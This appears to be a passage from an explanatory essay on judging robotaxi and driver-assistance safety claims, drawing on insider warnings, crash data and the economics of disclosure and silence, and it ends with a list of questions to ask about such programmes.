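Executives have access to more evidence than anyone else, but they also have to think about sales targets and share prices. Tesla's finance chief told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Outsiders can at least check how an executive's earlier claims turned out. In July 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would serve half the US population by the end of that year. The following May, Tesla had about 50 in Austin, according to city officials' figures cited by Reuters. That prediction was about growth, not safety, but it is still a reason to discount his other forecasts about the same cars.

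A company's statements deserve more trust when they make its product look worse. Tesla says in small print on its website that FSD needs active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. It has often cited such disclaimers when people sue it over crashes, so they are probably a better guide than its marketing to what it is prepared to defend in court. Companies can also earn trust by making narrower claims. John Scanlon, a safety researcher at Waymo, told Reuters, "You need very specific research questions and very specific conclusions."

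Outside experts usually have no stake in the launch, and they can spot a bad argument even though they lack the company's data. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would need Tesla's crash records to work out how often cars using Full Self-Driving crash, but he didn't need them to object to the company's comparison with much older cars. Experts also have reputations to protect, and one who has criticised a company for years may be slow to accept good news about it.

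### What makes a warning more believable?

A warning is strong evidence if people would rarely give it about a safe system. "Someone will get hurt" is weak evidence, because it comes true for almost any large fleet. Tesla's staff warned that a rubber seal over the radar could trap snow and ice, a much more specific prediction that could easily have been wrong but turned out to be right.

Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives is good evidence because he wrote it before the harm, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But in a company where ten engineers object to every safe release, a reporter who searches the files after a crash has a good chance of finding a memo that seems to predict it. Such a memo is stronger evidence if the company received few others like it.

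Agreement between witnesses strengthens a warning if they reached their views separately. In the numerical example, a second independent warning of the same strength would raise the passenger's estimate from 45% to 62%, and a third to 76%. If all three employees had watched the same clip, the estimate should stay close to 45%. Nine labellers who did similar work for the same company are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent witnesses.

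The evidence about school buses is a better example of independent agreement. The Dawn Project, a technology-safety group, ran advertisements during the 2023 and 2024 Super Bowls showing Teslas using FSD fail to stop for school buses. Former Tesla employees gave Reuters accounts that support the advertisements, which viewers could otherwise have dismissed as campaigning. Two said they had seen similar clips inside the company, and five said teams there were working on the problem. The advertisements may have prompted some of that work, so the accounts of the clips are stronger confirmation.

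People also have less reason to invent a warning that will harm them. Kim Gwang-ho lost his job at Hyundai after reporting its engine fault. But he later received an award, and the hope of a reward could tempt others to exaggerate, though an unfounded report earns nothing. Even a warning that harms the speaker shows only that they are sincere, and a sincere engineer can be wrong about the danger.

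### When is a company's silence bad news?

An outsider also has to interpret what the company leaves out. In 1981 two economists argued that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by telling them the exact number.

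*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains how the same reasoning applies to several competing companies. The company with the best results publishes them. Buyers then know that none of the silent companies is the best, so the second-best company publishes too, and so on until every company has published. Economists call this "unravelling".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A salesman has data *x* about a product of quality *θ*. He can hide some of the data but can't falsify it, and he makes a report *r(x)*. He could always reveal everything, so he will only hide something if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as it would with the full data:

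E[*θ* | *x*] ≤ E[*θ* | *r(x)*]

The left side is the buyer's estimate from the full data, and the right side is the estimate from the report. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives won't be too optimistic on average, so both sides must equal the product's average quality when averaged over all the data the salesman might have. Since the right side is also never lower than the left, the two must always be equal. The salesman therefore gains nothing by hiding data.

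By this logic, a robotaxi company that advertises that its cars detect children from "at least 10 metres" probably can't say 15.

The result depends on assumptions that often fail. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) include two of them: the seller always has the information and buyers know this, and disclosing it costs nothing. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to detect that something is missing. But *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions, in its review of earlier research, that a company can avoid running a test so that nobody can demand the result. Passengers also don't know which tests a robotaxi company has run, so they can't tell when a result is missing.

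Disclosing test results can reveal trade secrets and invite lawsuits, so safe companies also have a reason to stay silent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every unsafe company withholds its results and so do 10% of safe ones. If the passenger initially sees a 30% chance that the company is unsafe, its silence should raise his estimate to 81%. If instead 70% of safe companies withhold their results for fear of rivals and lawsuits, silence should raise it only to 38%.

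The passenger should therefore ask how good a reason the company has for withholding each item. It has a better reason to withhold a sensor design, which rivals could copy, than a mileage figure, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Even so, it would have been a mistake to assume the worst about Tesla's robotaxi crashes because its secrecy looked suspicious. When Tesla released the written accounts, the driving system didn't seem to be at fault in most of them.

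Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few figures. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This rule is useful for reading a company's safety web page, because the company chose which figures to include.

Most people don't assume the worst when someone withholds information. Jin and colleagues ran an experiment with 324 people in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another. The first player earned more if the second guessed high, while the second earned more for guessing accurately. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Players earned more by hiding a 2 because the guessers tended to guess too high when the number was hidden. The guessers learned to assume the worst only when they were told the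 hidden number after every round and had also played the other role. Robotaxi passengers don't get this feedback, because someone who trusts a secretive company and arrives safely never finds out what it was hiding.

Grossman suggests looking at warranties when quality is too hard to verify. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can easily tell whether it breaks down, so a seller who won't cover breakdowns gives the buyer reason to be suspicious. Similarly, a robotaxi company could promise to pay for every injury its software causes. Outsiders could infer less from a driver-assistance company's refusal to make this promise, because those crashes also depend on the driver and Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product. A promise to pay also can't compensate someone who dies.

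### Insiders, crash data or proof?

An engineer who has studied the recordings knows things that outsiders can't reconstruct, which is a reason to defer to insiders. But insiders disagree. Executives are insiders too, and so were the Tesla engineers who supported Musk on radar. An outsider who doesn't know how many of the relevant engineers agree is deferring to whoever spoke to a reporter.

Others would defer to crash data, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives for speaking. Independent researchers found that Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers do, and a few employees' worries shouldn't outweigh that in judging the cars' overall performance. But crash data comes too late for the first victims, and a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record shows much about deaths. Companies also influence which figures the public sees. In a June 2026 letter to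 NHTSA, Senator Markey's office warned that Tesla's safety claims "may shape how drivers use" FSD. A driver who believes the figures may watch the road less, which would make the car more dangerous than its record suggests.

A third option is to require proof from the company before it puts the cars on the road. The company holds the evidence, so it can produce a convincing argument far more easily than an outsider can refute one. Engineers also wouldn't have to prove that a disaster will happen, which is impossible. The best objection is that some of the proof doesn't exist until the cars have driven a long way. A strict rule could keep out cars that would have saved lives, and a lax one could reward companies for producing impressive paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod.

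Regulators should require proof, because they have the power to demand it and can make this less burdensome by giving permission in stages. A company might first have to show that a few cars can operate safely in daylight with safety operators, then use what it learns to argue for driving at night. Passengers can't demand proof, so they should start with the crash record if someone independent has checked it. A specific, well-supported warning should then override the overall crash record for the situation it describes.

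But if the engineer is right about people crossing at night, pedestrians are in more danger than the passenger. Unlike the passenger, who can choose another taxi, they can't choose which cars drive down their street. This is a strong reason not to leave the decision to customers.

### Questions to ask about any programme

A reporter, a city official or a passenger could ask:

- Who can stop the system, and have they ever done so when other leaders wanted to continue?
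- What result would make the company stop, and did it choose that result before seeing the data?
- Does the safety record come from the same software, in the same kind of place, with the same amount of human supervision?
- What does the company withhold that its competitors publish?
- Does the warning describe a particular failure, and has the company answered that point or only cited its average record?
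- When did the employee first put the warning in writing, and does anyone with separate access to the evidence agree?
- What do the employee and the executives each stand to gain or lose if people believe them?
- Who pays if the software injures someone?
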